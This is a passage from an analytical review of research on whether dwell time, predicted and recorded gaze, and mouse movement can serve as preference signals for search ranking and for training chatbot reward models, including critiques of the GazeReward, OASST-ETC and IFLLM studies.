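The difference between chosen and required effort would explain this pattern. Someone who reads Usenet for pleasure can leave an article at any moment and lose nothing. Konstan and colleagues found that readers typically wanted only 5 to 30% of the articles in a group, and could dismiss an unwanted one in a few seconds. A reader who stays for a minute has had plenty of chances to leave, so most of that minute is chosen effort.

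Someone searching for a pharmacy's opening hours may need only five seconds on a perfect page but a minute on a bad one, because they have to look through all of it to establish that the hours aren't there. On both pages, most of the time is needed just to find the hours or rule them out, and this takes longer on the worse page.

A short display time can also mean that somebody wants to keep a document. Oard and Kim describe an experiment with journal articles in which every document that people printed was relevant, though many had been on screen only briefly. Presumably people printed them to read on paper.

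None of these studies tested the explanation directly, and the news and search studies differed in other ways. A correlation is easier to find when quality varies widely, and most Usenet articles were unwanted, while the PhD students had already selected their pages. The students also rated pages up to a week after seeing them. But they were working on their own tasks without a laboratory deadline, so time pressure and artificial topics can't fully explain the weak results in search.

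Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, shows mathematically how satisfied and disappointed searchers can leave identical records. In Ma's model, a person looks at results one at a time and ends up with

payoff = value of the best option − cost per look × number of looks

A searcher's best option may be a result on the page or something they already had. Suppose the effort of opening a result subtracts 1 from the value of whatever they choose. One traveller opens the first result, finds a hotel worth 10 to them and stops, for a net value of 9. Another opens the first result and finds it so poor that the rest of the list is probably bad too, so they go back to a hotel they already knew, worth 3, for a net value of 2. The log records one look in both cases, but a record of who made a booking would distinguish the two travellers.

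The model also predicts that mediocre results keep people searching, since an excellent one ends the search and a terrible one can make the person give up. Longer searches would then be a poor sign of satisfaction. Search length can still be informative to a developer who has a good account of why people stop. Ma used the model to interpret how far down the list users of the Chinese search engine Baidu had looked, and trained a ranking system on those interpretations. The system's rankings agreed with expert judgements more closely than those of comparable systems trained on clicks.

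### Search with generated answers

Many search engines now place an AI overview, a summary written by a language model, above the list of results. Search researchers commonly treat more than 30 seconds on a clicked page as a sign of satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that a person may spend that long on a page because the overview failed to answer the question, or because it answered the question so well that the person became curious about a related topic. The clicked page could be excellent in both cases, so a developer can't judge the overview from the time spent on the page alone.

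Wang and colleagues collected ratings of AI overviews for 554 queries in a laboratory and 6,589 queries on a commercial search engine. They trained a language model to interpret each piece of behaviour using the query, the overview and the text of any page the person had opened. The model first classifies the behaviour as counting for the overview, against it or neither way, then predicts the person's rating. It predicted ratings better than the existing methods they compared it with. Because the model also used the text and several other kinds of behaviour, this is evidence for interpreting time in context, but not for using time alone.

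Satisfaction can also stay the same when behaviour changes. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a summary of an experiment from the Indian School of Business, reports that Google's AI overviews reduced visits to publishers' websites. People who did click through spent about as long on the sites as those who searched without overviews. The two groups were almost equally satisfied with their searches.

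Some developers apply a time threshold to the generated answer itself. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes live tests that counted more than five seconds on an answer as "indicating high utility". The tests also, usefully, tracked how often people stayed for less than 1.5 seconds and how often they immediately rephrased their query. But staying for five seconds mainly shows that somebody started reading. A person could get the correct opening hours from a one-line answer in less time than that, and would probably spend longer on a confusing answer of five paragraphs.

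Timing is even harder to interpret in longer exchanges. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) analysed conversations in which people were looking for information. The typical pause between messages was related to satisfaction, but not linearly, so an extra ten seconds doesn't mean the same thing when added to a short pause as when added to a long one.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) measured how long people spent reviewing a language model's answers and found no detectable difference between answers that met the task's constraints and answers that broke one. But participants spent 23% less time on an answer if the model had first asked them clarifying questions, whether or not the answer was correct. Some participants may have missed the errors, in which case review time could still reflect what they thought of the answers. Even so, using review time to select training examples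 would not have helped a developer avoid the faulty ones.

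## Gaze features in preference training

Most research on gaze in preference training uses predicted gaze, a model's estimate of how long a typical person would look at each word, whereas the search studies timed people viewing the actual page. In GazeReward, the main example, reward models given both text and predicted gaze picked the preferred answer more often than those given text alone, but it is doubtful whether the improvement has anything to do with what people liked.

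### How GazeReward works

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, López-Cardona, Segura and colleagues explain that a reward model has to score new responses that nobody has read, so there is no recorded gaze for it to use. GazeReward therefore first passes the prompt and response to a gaze predictor, whose weights stay frozen while the reward model trains.

The researchers tried two gaze predictors. The smaller one has 17.5 million parameters and predicts only the total reading time for each token. The larger one has 125 million and predicts five measures, including the duration of the first fixation, the number of fixations and the share of readers who looked at the word at all. Both were trained on public eye-tracking datasets of 12 to 84 readers each, none of whom were reading chatbot answers.

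The next step is to match up the tokens, because the gaze predictor and the reward model split words differently. In the paper's example, the predictor splits "astrophotography" into three tokens with reading times of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16. Its developers trained the predictor on durations they had rescaled and sorted into groups, so these values aren't in milliseconds. The reward model splits the same word into five tokens, so GazeReward adds up the three values and divides the total equally among the five, giving each 6.58.

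A small network called a projector then turns each token's gaze numbers into a vector. This vector is as long as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the reward model. The projector has about 530,000 parameters and is trained along with the reward model.

Finally, GazeReward combines the two inputs. One version adds each gaze vector to the embedding of its token. The other places the sequence of gaze vectors before the text, between two special markers. The model is then trained like any other reward model.

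### How large the gains are

The researchers used two datasets, OASST1 and HelpSteer2. Volunteers wrote and ranked the conversations in OASST1, and the researchers took the two most distinct responses to each prompt. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response for helpfulness, and the higher-scoring response counted as preferred. After setting some data aside, the researchers had 6,567 training pairs from OASST1 and 5,938 from HelpSteer2.

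For each of three base models, the researchers trained reward models with and without gaze features, using three random seeds for each setup. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. The table shows the best gaze version for each base model.

| Test set | Base model | Without gaze | With gaze | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
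| OASST1 (416 pairs) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 4.3 | 6.6% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 6.0 | 9.2% |
| | Mistral-7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 4.7 | 7.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (364 pairs) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% | 7.6 | 13.9% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 62.4% | 9.1 | 17.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 54.1% | 58.7% | 4.6 | 8.5% |

The paper's headline claim of gains above 10% refers to the last column. A rise from 54.7% to 62.3% is 7.6 percentage points, which is 13.9% of 54.7. None of the gains on these two test sets reaches 10 percentage points.

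The test sets are also small, so it matters which pairs happened to end up in them. The standard error measures the typical size of this kind of luck. For an accuracy p on n pairs, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 2.3 percentage points for an accuracy of 65.9% on 416 pairs, and 2.6 points for 54.7% on 364 pairs. With gaze features added, Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked about 18 more pairs correctly on OASST1 and 28 more on HelpSteer2.

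Testing both models on the same pairs removes some of the chance variation in the measured gain, because a pair that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. How much it removes depends on how often the models disagree, which the paper doesn't report. If exactly one model was right on a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the gain would be about 2.2 points on OASST1 and 2.3 on HelpSteer2. The OASST1 gain would then be about two standard errors, which is borderline, and the HelpSteer2 gain more than three.

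The paper's own error figures are smaller, at 0.5 points for the OASST1 baseline and 0.1 to 0.3 points for the best gaze versions, but they measure only how much accuracy varied between seeds on the same 416 pairs.

The consistency of the results is better evidence. The researchers tried 30 combinations of dataset, base model, gaze features and method of combining them, and all 30 beat the corresponding baseline on average. The combinations share test pairs and baselines, so they are far from 30 independent experiments, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

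The researchers also tested the models trained on OASST1 on RewardBench, a public benchmark whose 2,985 comparisons give a standard error of less than one point. Mistral-7B's accuracy was 41.2% without gaze features and 60.5% with them, a difference far too large to be sampling error. Guessing would score 50%, so the version without gaze chose the worse answer more often than not. Perhaps it had learned a pattern from OASST1, such as favouring long answers, that lowered its accuracy on the benchmark. The extra input evidently changed what the reward model learned, but an improvement on such a poor baseline doesn't show that gaze was the reason.

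### Why predicted gaze adds no information

GazeReward calculates its gaze features from the prompt and the response, which the reward model already receives. Nobody tracked the eyes of the annotators who judged these responses, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the gaze of people who were making the choices.

Suppose one annotator loved an answer and read it three times, while another skimmed it and rejected it. The predictor outputs the same numbers in both cases. It would output the same numbers if nobody had ever read the answer. In probability notation, where the vertical bar means "given",

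P(A preferred | text, predicted gaze) = P(A preferred | text)

Strictly speaking, the predicted gaze features contain no information about preferences that the text doesn't, although *Seeing Eye to AI* describes them as "valuable information for capturing human preferences". Anyone who knows the text can calculate the features, so learning their values can't change that person's estimate of which answer the annotator picked.

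If the gains are real, they must come from how the reward model learns. The gaze features might make useful information about the text easier to use. The projector also adds parameters, though only 530,000 compared with 8 billion. Putting gaze vectors before the text lengthens the input, which gives the reward model more room for intermediate calculations and may make the length of an answer easier to detect.

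Another possibility is regularisation, which means anything that stops a model from memorising its training data. The projector randomly switches off some of its values during training, which is a common form of regularisation. A reward model can easily memorise too much when it has only about 6,000 training pairs, so even a meaningless extra input might help if it disrupts the memorising.

A defender of GazeReward can accept the equation and still expect gaze to help, because the equation describes an ideal learner that extracts everything relevant from the text, and a reward model trained on 6,567 pairs is far from ideal. An answer's word count is also a function of the text, yet a reward model might do better if a developer supplied it. The gaze predictor has already learned from real readers where people slow down, and a reward model might need many more preference pairs to learn the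 same thing.

This is a good reply, and if it is right, GazeReward is useful engineering. But the predictor learned how people read in general, which depends heavily on word length, rarity and surprisal. Better predictions might therefore show only that reading difficulty affects preference, not that people look longer at what they like.

It is also unclear how much help a large language model needs with reading difficulty, since it was trained to predict words. But in Shain and colleagues' data, GPT-2 matched human reading better than larger models did, so a predictor trained on data from real readers could add information that the larger models lack.

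### Experiments that would settle it

Two controls could separate these explanations. The first would shuffle gaze values between responses, so that each response received another's values, and leave the projector and everything else unchanged. If the gain survived, the content of the gaze features couldn't be the cause, and the likely cause would be regularisation or extra computation. The second, milder control would shuffle the values among the words of a single response, which keeps the average and tests only whether it matters which word has which value.

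Word length and surprisal could also replace the gaze features. If they worked equally well, GazeReward would be an indirect measure of difficulty, and developers could skip the eye-tracking data. If the gaze features worked better, the predictor would have captured something else about human reading that would be worth identifying.

A third control would use a gaze predictor that had never been trained on eye movements. The larger predictor began as RoBERTa, a general language model, and was then trained on gaze data. Giving the reward model inputs from a RoBERTa without that training would show how much the human readers' eye movements contributed.

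The appendices of *Seeing Eye to AI* cover the datasets, the predictors, token matching, and how the learning rate and batch size were chosen, but include none of these controls. The main results do compare different sets of gaze features, which performed similarly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on OASST1, the three sets scored 69.0%, 70.2% and 70.0% when placed in front of the text. We would expect similar scores if all the sets measured difficulty, but also if almost any extra input helped.

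The researchers name the lack of suitable gaze data as a limitation and suggest recording people's gaze as they read chatbot answers. Some of them later did this for the OASST-ETC dataset.

### Spreading gaze over neighbouring words

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built on GazeReward in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. They start from the fact that readers see more than the word they are looking at. In English, people take in useful information from about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the point they are fixating and 14 or 15 to the right. GazeReward assigns all of a word's predicted reading time to that word. Lee and colleagues spread it over the neighbouring tokens along a bell curve that can be wider on one side than on the other. A token at a distance d receives a share proportional to

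exp(−d² / (2 × width²))

The reward model learns the two widths during training. In the most accurate version on OASST1, they averaged 0.80 tokens to the left and 3.47 to the right. If each word and the full stop count as one token in the earlier sentence "Police said Abernathy did not cause the crash.", then with these widths "Abernathy" would keep about 20% of its predicted reading time and about 17% would go to "not".

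With gaze vectors placed in front of the text, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 68.4% to 74.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 69.2% to 74.8% for Llama-3-8B, averaged over six seeds. When the researchers added the vectors to the text embeddings instead, the gains were only 1.6 and 1.9 points. The baseline in every case was a version of GazeReward that already used predicted gaze. Lee and colleagues report no results for text alone, so their experiment shows that spread-out gaze works better than gaze tied to single words, but not whether gaze helps.

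The baseline averages agree well with the original experiments, in which the matching versions of GazeReward scored 69.0% and 69.3%. But the original researchers reported a spread between runs of 0.4 and 0.6 points over three seeds, while Lee and colleagues found standard deviations of 3.9 and 4.9 points over six.

Three seeds may have been too few to show how unstable training is. If reward models without gaze also vary by 3.9 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which makes GazeReward's 4.3-point gain on OASST1 much less certain. But the two teams didn't use identical setups, and text-only training may be steadier. Lee and colleagues suspect that noise in the gaze values for individual tokens causes the instability, and that spreading the values smooths it out. With their method, the standard deviation fell to 1.6 and 1.3 points.

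They also tested which part of the method mattered, using Llama-3-8B:

| How the predicted reading time was spread | Accuracy | Standard deviation over six seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.2% | 4.9 |
| Evenly over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% | 1.2 |
| Bell curve, fixed at four times as wide to the right | 71.5% | 2.3 |
| Bell curve, one learned width for both sides | 74.2% | 1.9 |
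| Bell curve, separate learned widths | 74.8% | 1.3 |

The asymmetry that motivated the method made little difference. A symmetrical curve, which doesn't resemble the way people read English, came within 0.6 points of the best version and beat the fixed curve based on human vision by 2.7 points. Smoothing with a learned width seems to account for most of the gain.

On HelpSteer2, the learned curve was even wider on the left (3.2 tokens against 1.9), the reverse of the human pattern. Lee and colleagues suggest that the preferred and rejected responses in HelpSteer2 are often too similar to give a clear training signal. If so, the widths depend on the preference data as well as on human vision.

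The largest gain came on UltraFeedback, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 74.2%. An AI model, not human annotators, rated the responses in that dataset, so the spread-out gaze features can't have captured what annotators looked at or enjoyed.

### Rewarding the words that take longest to read

Higher accuracy on test pairs matters little unless it helps train a chatbot. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted gaze in full reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained chatbots with a GazeReward-style reward model. In another, they left the reward model unchanged and used gaze to assign credit for a response's score to particular words.

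A reward model normally gives one score to a whole response. With the second method, token i receives the share

e^(tᵢ) / (e^(t₁) + e^(t₂) + … + e^(tₙ))

of that score, where t is a token's predicted total reading time. If three tokens have predicted times of 1, 2 and 3, they receive 9%, 24% and 67%. When the score is negative, the token that takes longest to read gets most of the blame.

Galliamov and colleagues justify this by calling total reading time a strong proxy for a token's "processing load and its importance in human evaluation". Processing load and importance are different constructs, and the method depends on reading time being a proxy for importance.

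As support, the researchers point out that predicted gaze is highest for nouns and verbs, which carry much of a sentence's content. But they calculated each word's gaze by summing the values of its tokens, so words that split into more tokens tend to score higher. Determiners such as "the" scored about a seventh as much as verbs, and some of that gap may come from the summing.

Training was faster with gaze data. With one chatbot, it levelled off after 41 steps without gaze, 28 with the gaze-based reward model and 22 with gaze-based credit. With the other, it took 53, 29 and 31 steps. The final quality, as scored by a separate reward model, was about the same, so the benefit was in computing time.

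Gaze may not be needed to speed up training. An earlier method from Chan and colleagues did so by dividing the score across the response using the reward model's own attention weights. Galliamov and colleagues compared gaze-based credit only with a single score for the whole response, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the benefit came from gaze or from dividing the score. A fairer comparison would divide the score according to shuffled reading times.

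### Recorded gaze and grammatical sentences

*AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) used the eye movements of people who had read the sentences in question, so the argument that predicted gaze adds no information doesn't apply to it. Its aim was to improve direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns only which of two responses is better. Readers tend to slow down and look back more when a sentence breaks a grammatical rule, especially when the violation is serious, so their gaze might show how large the difference between two sentences is.

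The data consist of 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. Each of the 38 people in the final data read one sentence from every pair. In training, the grammatical sentence counts as the preferred response. Nobody asked the readers which sentence they liked, so the "human preferences" in the paper's title are grammaticality labels. A grammatical sentence can still be false, dull or rude. Gaze serves here as a measure of difficulty, and it is a reasonable measure of how much a grammatical error disrupts reading.

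Bondar and colleagues add a second term to the DPO penalty:

added penalty = similarity × gaze distance

Similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how alike the language model's internal representations of the two sentences are. Gaze distance measures how differently people read them, based on features such as the number of fixations and the total fixation time. If the gaze distance is 2 and the similarity is 0.9, the added penalty is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Reducing the similarity to 0.1 would cut the penalty to 0.2. Training therefore pushes the representations of two sentences further apart when people read the sentences differently.

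The gaze distance has no direction. If readers had struggled with the grammatical sentence and read the ungrammatical one easily, the distance and the penalty would be the same. Only the label indicates which sentence is better. This makes the method fairly safe, since a long reading time cannot count for or against a sentence.

The researchers trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and asked it whether new sentences were grammatical. Some resembled the training sentences and others were quite different. They ran each trained version with three seeds.

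| Training | Accuracy on similar sentences | Accuracy on different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Mistral model) | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO with labels only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO plus similarity, without gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO plus similarity × gaze distance | 80.2% | 79.3% |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse, perhaps because there were only 153 pairs. The similarity term alone accounted for about half of the improvement over ordinary DPO. Adding the gaze distance raised the score by a further 3.9 points on similar sentences and 5.6 on different ones. This is better evidence for gaze than anything in the GazeReward experiments, because these researchers compared results with and without gaze.

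The comparison still has a weakness. Gaze distance scales the added penalty, so removing the distance can also change the penalty's strength. Bondar and colleagues didn't run a shuffled control, which would have kept the overall strength the same by giving each pair the gaze distance of another pair.

Differences between the sentences also may not explain the whole gain. Nobody read both sentences of a pair, so each gaze distance compares two people. A slow reader paired with a fast one produces a large distance even if the sentences are equally easy. The researchers drew 20 pairings of readers for each pair of sentences.

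Averaging over readers slightly lowered accuracy on different sentences, from 79.3% to 78.2%, even though it should cancel out most of these personal differences and leave a cleaner measure of the sentences. When the researchers used only counts, such as the number of fixations, averaging lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 73.1%, just below the version with no gaze data. Part of the benefit of gaze data may therefore have come from the random variation that different readers introduced into training.

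## Recorded gaze and mouse movement: time read in opposite directions

Two research teams recorded people's gaze as they judged chatbot responses and drew opposite conclusions about reading time. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) found that people spent longer per word on the worse response. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) holds that people spend longer on the response they like. They can both be right, because the first team measured time per word and the second total time.

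### Slower reading of rejected responses

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took 360 prompts from the OASST1 dataset and, for each one, kept the two responses that the dataset's volunteers had ranked furthest apart. The 24 participants each judged 30 prompts and could skip up to 15 that they felt unqualified to assess. A laboratory eye-tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second while they read one response and then the other, before choosing between them.

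The responses averaged 58 words, and total reading time averaged 0.53 seconds per word. On the rejected responses, participants spent more time per word (d = −0.20), made longer first fixations (−0.18) and made more fixations per word (−0.17). Cohen's d is a difference divided by its standard deviation, and the minus sign means the chosen responses had the lower value. A d of 0.20 is small. If the differences follow a bell curve, participants would spend more time per word on the rejected response in about 58 of every 100 pairs.

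Word length doesn't explain this. Longer words did take longer to read, with a correlation of 0.43, but the chosen responses had longer words on average, which should have raised their time per word.

The chosen responses also had more words, and people may skim more when a text is long. The researchers divided the prompts among eight groups of three readers. The four groups with the longest responses averaged 0.46 to 0.49 seconds per word, and the four with the shortest averaged 0.50 to 0.65. Each group had different readers, so this is only weak evidence of skimming. The rejected responses may also have been harder to follow. A gaze predictor, which has no preferences, also predicted slightly longer reading times for them, so part of the difference probably comes from the text itself.

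The labels are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to connect gaze with liking. Participants chose the response they preferred for every prompt, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues sorted the responses by the original OASST1 labels, because developers would use those labels in training and other researchers could reproduce the results. The participants' choices matched the labels in only 58% of trials, and in only 42% in one group, where guessing would give 50%, so readers often preferred the "rejected" response. The experiment shows that people read a text slightly more slowly if other people had ranked it low. Testing whether they slow down on text they dislike would require sorting the responses by each reader's own choice.

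### Webcams, mouse movement and total time

Chang and colleagues wanted signals that a company could collect from ordinary users. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and let them pick topics they wanted to learn about. The workers asked chatbots at least three questions about each topic. In about half of the tasks, they saw answers from two chatbots side by side and said which they preferred. Software used their webcams to estimate where they were looking, and recorded this and the mouse's position about ten times a second. The researchers removed 24 of the 83 workers for poor data or weak summaries of what they had read, which left 59 in the dataset, called IFLLM.

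They then tried to predict which answer a worker had preferred in 695 pairs. Models that saw only the text were right about 55% of the time, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only 53% of the time. Most of the answers were decent and the workers didn't know the topics well, so the text may have contained few clues to their preferences. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 60.7% with every feature extracted from text length, gaze and mouse movement. It reached 64.2% with only the 50 most useful features.

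Measures of time were among the most useful features, and Chang and colleagues explain this by saying that "users tend to spend more time on the response they like". However, their usefulness to a random forest shows only that the forest relied on time, not whether more time counted for or against an answer. The researchers plotted the direction of only one feature, how far into the right-hand answer a worker had read. Workers who got further were more likely to prefer that answer, although the effect levelled off. But how far a worker reads is a different measure from how long they read, and a worker can get further into a long answer than into a short one.

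### How both results can be true

The claim about total time is still plausible, and it doesn't contradict the laboratory results. Total time is the number of words multiplied by the time per word. The figures in this table are invented, but they are close to the averages in OASST-ETC:

| Response | Words | Seconds per word | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 70 | 0.50 | 35.0 s |
| Rejected | 45 | 0.56 | 25.2 s |

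The chosen response gets almost ten seconds more in total, and the rejected one gets more time per word. This happens whenever the chosen response is longer by a larger factor than the one by which the rejected response is slower to read. Here, the chosen response is 56% longer and the rejected one is only 12% slower. (Readers in OASST-ETC skipped about half of the words, so real totals would be lower. If they skipped the same share of each response, the order would stay the same.)

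A developer who took total time as a sign of liking would favour the first response, while one who used time per word would favour the second. In both cases, the length and difficulty of the text could explain the difference, so the developer would have learned nothing about the reader's opinion. IFLLM doesn't divide any of its time features by the length of the answer, although the random forest was also given the lengths and could have roughly corrected for them.

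### Why 64% is probably too high

Chang and colleagues tested the random forest with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the pairs into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. This method gives a reliable estimate only if the test pairs play no role in building the model. But they had picked their 50 best features with a forest trained on all the data, including the pairs they later used for testing.

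This matters because they chose from so many features. They split each reading session into 20 time windows and recorded the average reading position in each, for two answers and for both gaze and mouse, which alone makes 80 features. In a sample of 695 pairs, some of these will match the workers' preferences by chance. Selecting those features and testing them on the same pairs makes the model look better than it would be on new data.

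The 60.7% figure avoids this problem, so it is the better estimate. It is about five percentage points above the text models, or 36 more correct pairs. If the two kinds of model make unrelated mistakes, that gain is about two standard errors, so the effect is probably real. But the comparison changes the type of model as well as the data. A random forest trained only on answer lengths would have been a better baseline, because it would have shown how much the recorded behaviour added.

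Some of the recorded time was required effort. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so those who finished reading early had to wait, and had to look somewhere while they did. Total time is therefore a poor measure of interest, though workers could divide it between the two answers as they liked.

Workers also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. The software assigned chatbots to the two sides at random, so the difference shouldn't favour any chatbot over many pairs. But in a single pair, a few extra seconds spent on the right-hand answer may be due only to its position.

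Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. Removing the gaze features from the 50 selected features lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 62.7%, and removing the mouse features instead lowered it to 60.9%. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the mouse data's usefulness to scrolling. Long answers overflowed their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse into a box to read on. Mouse and gaze positions were strongly correlated for medium and long answers but weakly correlated for short ones.

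Scrolling is partly required effort, since anyone who wants to read a long answer to the end has to scroll. But a worker who has seen enough can stop, so the decision to keep scrolling may contain some information about value. A worker might also scroll to the end of a bad answer to confirm that it is bad.

### Training chatbots on mouse movement

The paper's most striking result is that mouse movement seemed to train better chatbots than the workers' stated preferences did. Chang and colleagues first trained eight small language models to imitate the collected answers, then applied DPO with preferences from different sources. GPT-4.1-mini, an AI model, scored each chatbot's answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the preference training.

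| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| 50 best features | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| 50 best features without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| 50 best features without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |

The paper's summary reports an accuracy of 64% and a near-tripling of the gain, from 0.12 to 0.35, but these figures come from two different models. The model with the best accuracy improved the chatbots by only 0.19.

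The comparison with stated preferences isn't like for like either. For the predicted preferences, the researchers used rDPO, a variant of DPO that they say puts more emphasis on choices the reward model was confident about. The workers' choices came without confidence scores, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for those. The gap between 0.35 and 0.11 therefore reflects a change in training method as well as data.

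The training method can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions from text and from gaze without the mouse data also used rDPO and did no better than the stated preferences. The random forest may have smoothed out careless choices by the workers. But if more accurate predictions of preference made better chatbots, adding gaze to the mouse data should have helped. Instead, it nearly halved the gain. Chang and colleagues suspect that the forest overfitted to noise in the gaze data. The standard errors are about 0.05, but they may not capture how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

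An AI judge's score is also not the same as endorsement by the people whose mouse movements were recorded. In a small check of one of the eight chatbots, two human workers rated each answer to 30 prompts. Their overall ratings rose by 0.38 after the chatbot was trained on the full set of 50 features. For training on the text predictions, the paper reports a fall of 0.41 in one place and 0.05 in another. GPT-4.1-mini's overall scores on the same prompts rose by 0.47 for both versions. The check left out the mouse-only version, which had produced the 0.35, and the version trained on stated preferences, so no human judge compared the two sources behind the main result.

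### Looking at an option before choosing it

The evidence for a link between gaze and preference is much better when people choose between two things they can take in at a glance. Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People divided their gaze evenly at first, then gradually shifted it towards the face they were about to choose, a pattern the researchers called the gaze cascade. The shift was weaker when people judged the shape of the faces instead.

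Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, built this into a mathematical model and tested it with eye-tracking. It extends the drift-diffusion model of accumulating evidence by assuming that people partly discount whichever option they aren't looking at. The average push towards option A at each moment is proportional to

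value of A − θ × value of B, while looking at A

θ × value of A − value of B, while looking at B

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two snacks are each worth 5 to someone and θ is 0.3. Looking at A gives a push of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 towards A, and looking at B gives an equal push towards B. If the person spends 60% of the time looking at A, the average push is 0.7 towards A, although they like both snacks equally.

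If annotators work the same way, a reward model could learn from their gaze as well as their clicks. Because the options are side by side and a person can look away from either at any moment, much of the looking is voluntary effort.

### Whether looking causes liking

The model assumes that looking at something makes people more likely to choose it, and Shimojo and colleagues had some experimental evidence for this. They alternated the two faces, showing one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. The faces appeared on opposite sides of the screen, so people had to move their eyes. After six repetitions, people chose the face they had looked at for longer about 59% of the time. The effect disappeared when both faces appeared in the centre of the screen and people didn't need to move their eyes.

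That effect is modest, and the natural shift of gaze before a choice can have another cause. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) used data from several experiments with snacks to test two predictions of models like the one Krajbich had helped develop.

In the equations, each look gives a push of 3.5 if both snacks are worth 5, but only 0.7 if both are worth 1. Where people look last should therefore predict their choice better when they like both snacks a lot, but it didn't. People who chose a snack they had earlier rated lower than the alternative should also have spent an especially long time looking at it, since something had to make up for its lower value, but they hadn't.

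Zylberberg and colleagues found that a simpler explanation fits much of the data. People decide, then look at the option they have picked and press the key. The eyes usually get there before the finger, so the recording shows gaze shifting "before the choice" even though the person has already decided. If this is right, the shift should continue after the key press, and it did. But people who looked longer at the first snack were more likely to choose it than this explanation allows, at least when they made only two or three looks. The researchers concluded that gaze before the key press probably reflects both the process of deciding and the decision already made.

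So looking probably influences choices a little, and a good part of the late shift follows a decision the person has already made. Neither effect helps a developer much. Looking that follows the decision mostly duplicates the information in the click. If looking changes the decision, anything that attracts the eye, such as a bold heading, could create a preference that the quality of the content doesn't justify.

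Where people look also depends on the question they are asked. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020), 31 hungry people chose between snacks. They looked longer at the snack they valued more when picking the one they would like to eat, and longer at the snack they valued less when picking the one they would rather not eat. The link between looking and choosing remained when the researchers ignored the last two fixations, so it wasn't only due to people looking at an option they had already chosen.

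The snacks were the same and only the instruction changed, so this is the strongest evidence against treating gaze as a direct measure of value. An annotator asked to pick the better answer may look longer at that answer, but if asked to pick the one that breaks a safety rule, they will probably look longer at the rule-breaking answer. A reward model that treated both kinds of gaze as approval would learn to reward rule-breaking.

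### Choosing between AI-generated images

Papadopoulos and colleagues brought this kind of experiment closer to AI training. Thirty people each saw 60 prompts, each with two AI-generated images side by side, chose the image they preferred and rated their confidence. They had no time limit and took 11 seconds on average to choose. They divided their gaze evenly between the images until about a second before the key press, then shifted toward the image they chose until they were looking at it about 80% of the time.

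Over the whole trial, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13. They also returned to the chosen image slightly more often, 3.3 times versus 2.9. The location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for the other gaze measures.

Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 67.6% as a sign that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial. But they removed only the location of the last fixation, and the viewing times still included the final second. If the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80% during that second, it gets about 0.65 seconds and the other image about 0.35. That difference of 0.30 seconds is larger than the chosen image's 0.17-second lead over the whole trial. The lead could therefore come entirely from the last second, when many people may already have decided. Repeating the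 prediction with the final second removed would show whether it does.

An effect of this size would also be hard to find in text. People can take in an image in a few glances, but they have to read a chatbot's answer word by word. In the earlier example, the longer answer got 9.8 seconds more than the shorter one, which is more than 50 times the extra time the chosen image got.

The researchers think that training reward models on gaze alone "may be premature", since asking people for their choice is easy and more accurate. They see more promise in using gaze to measure confidence. When people were unsure, they switched between the images 0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 when they were confident. The number of switches distinguished confident choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, against 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing "not confident". A developer could use the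 number of switches to identify doubtful labels, then give them less weight or send them to a second annotator. With text, though, an annotator may also switch back because they have forgotten what the other answer said, so frequent switching could be a sign of long answers as well as doubt.

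## Response time as preference strength in simple choices

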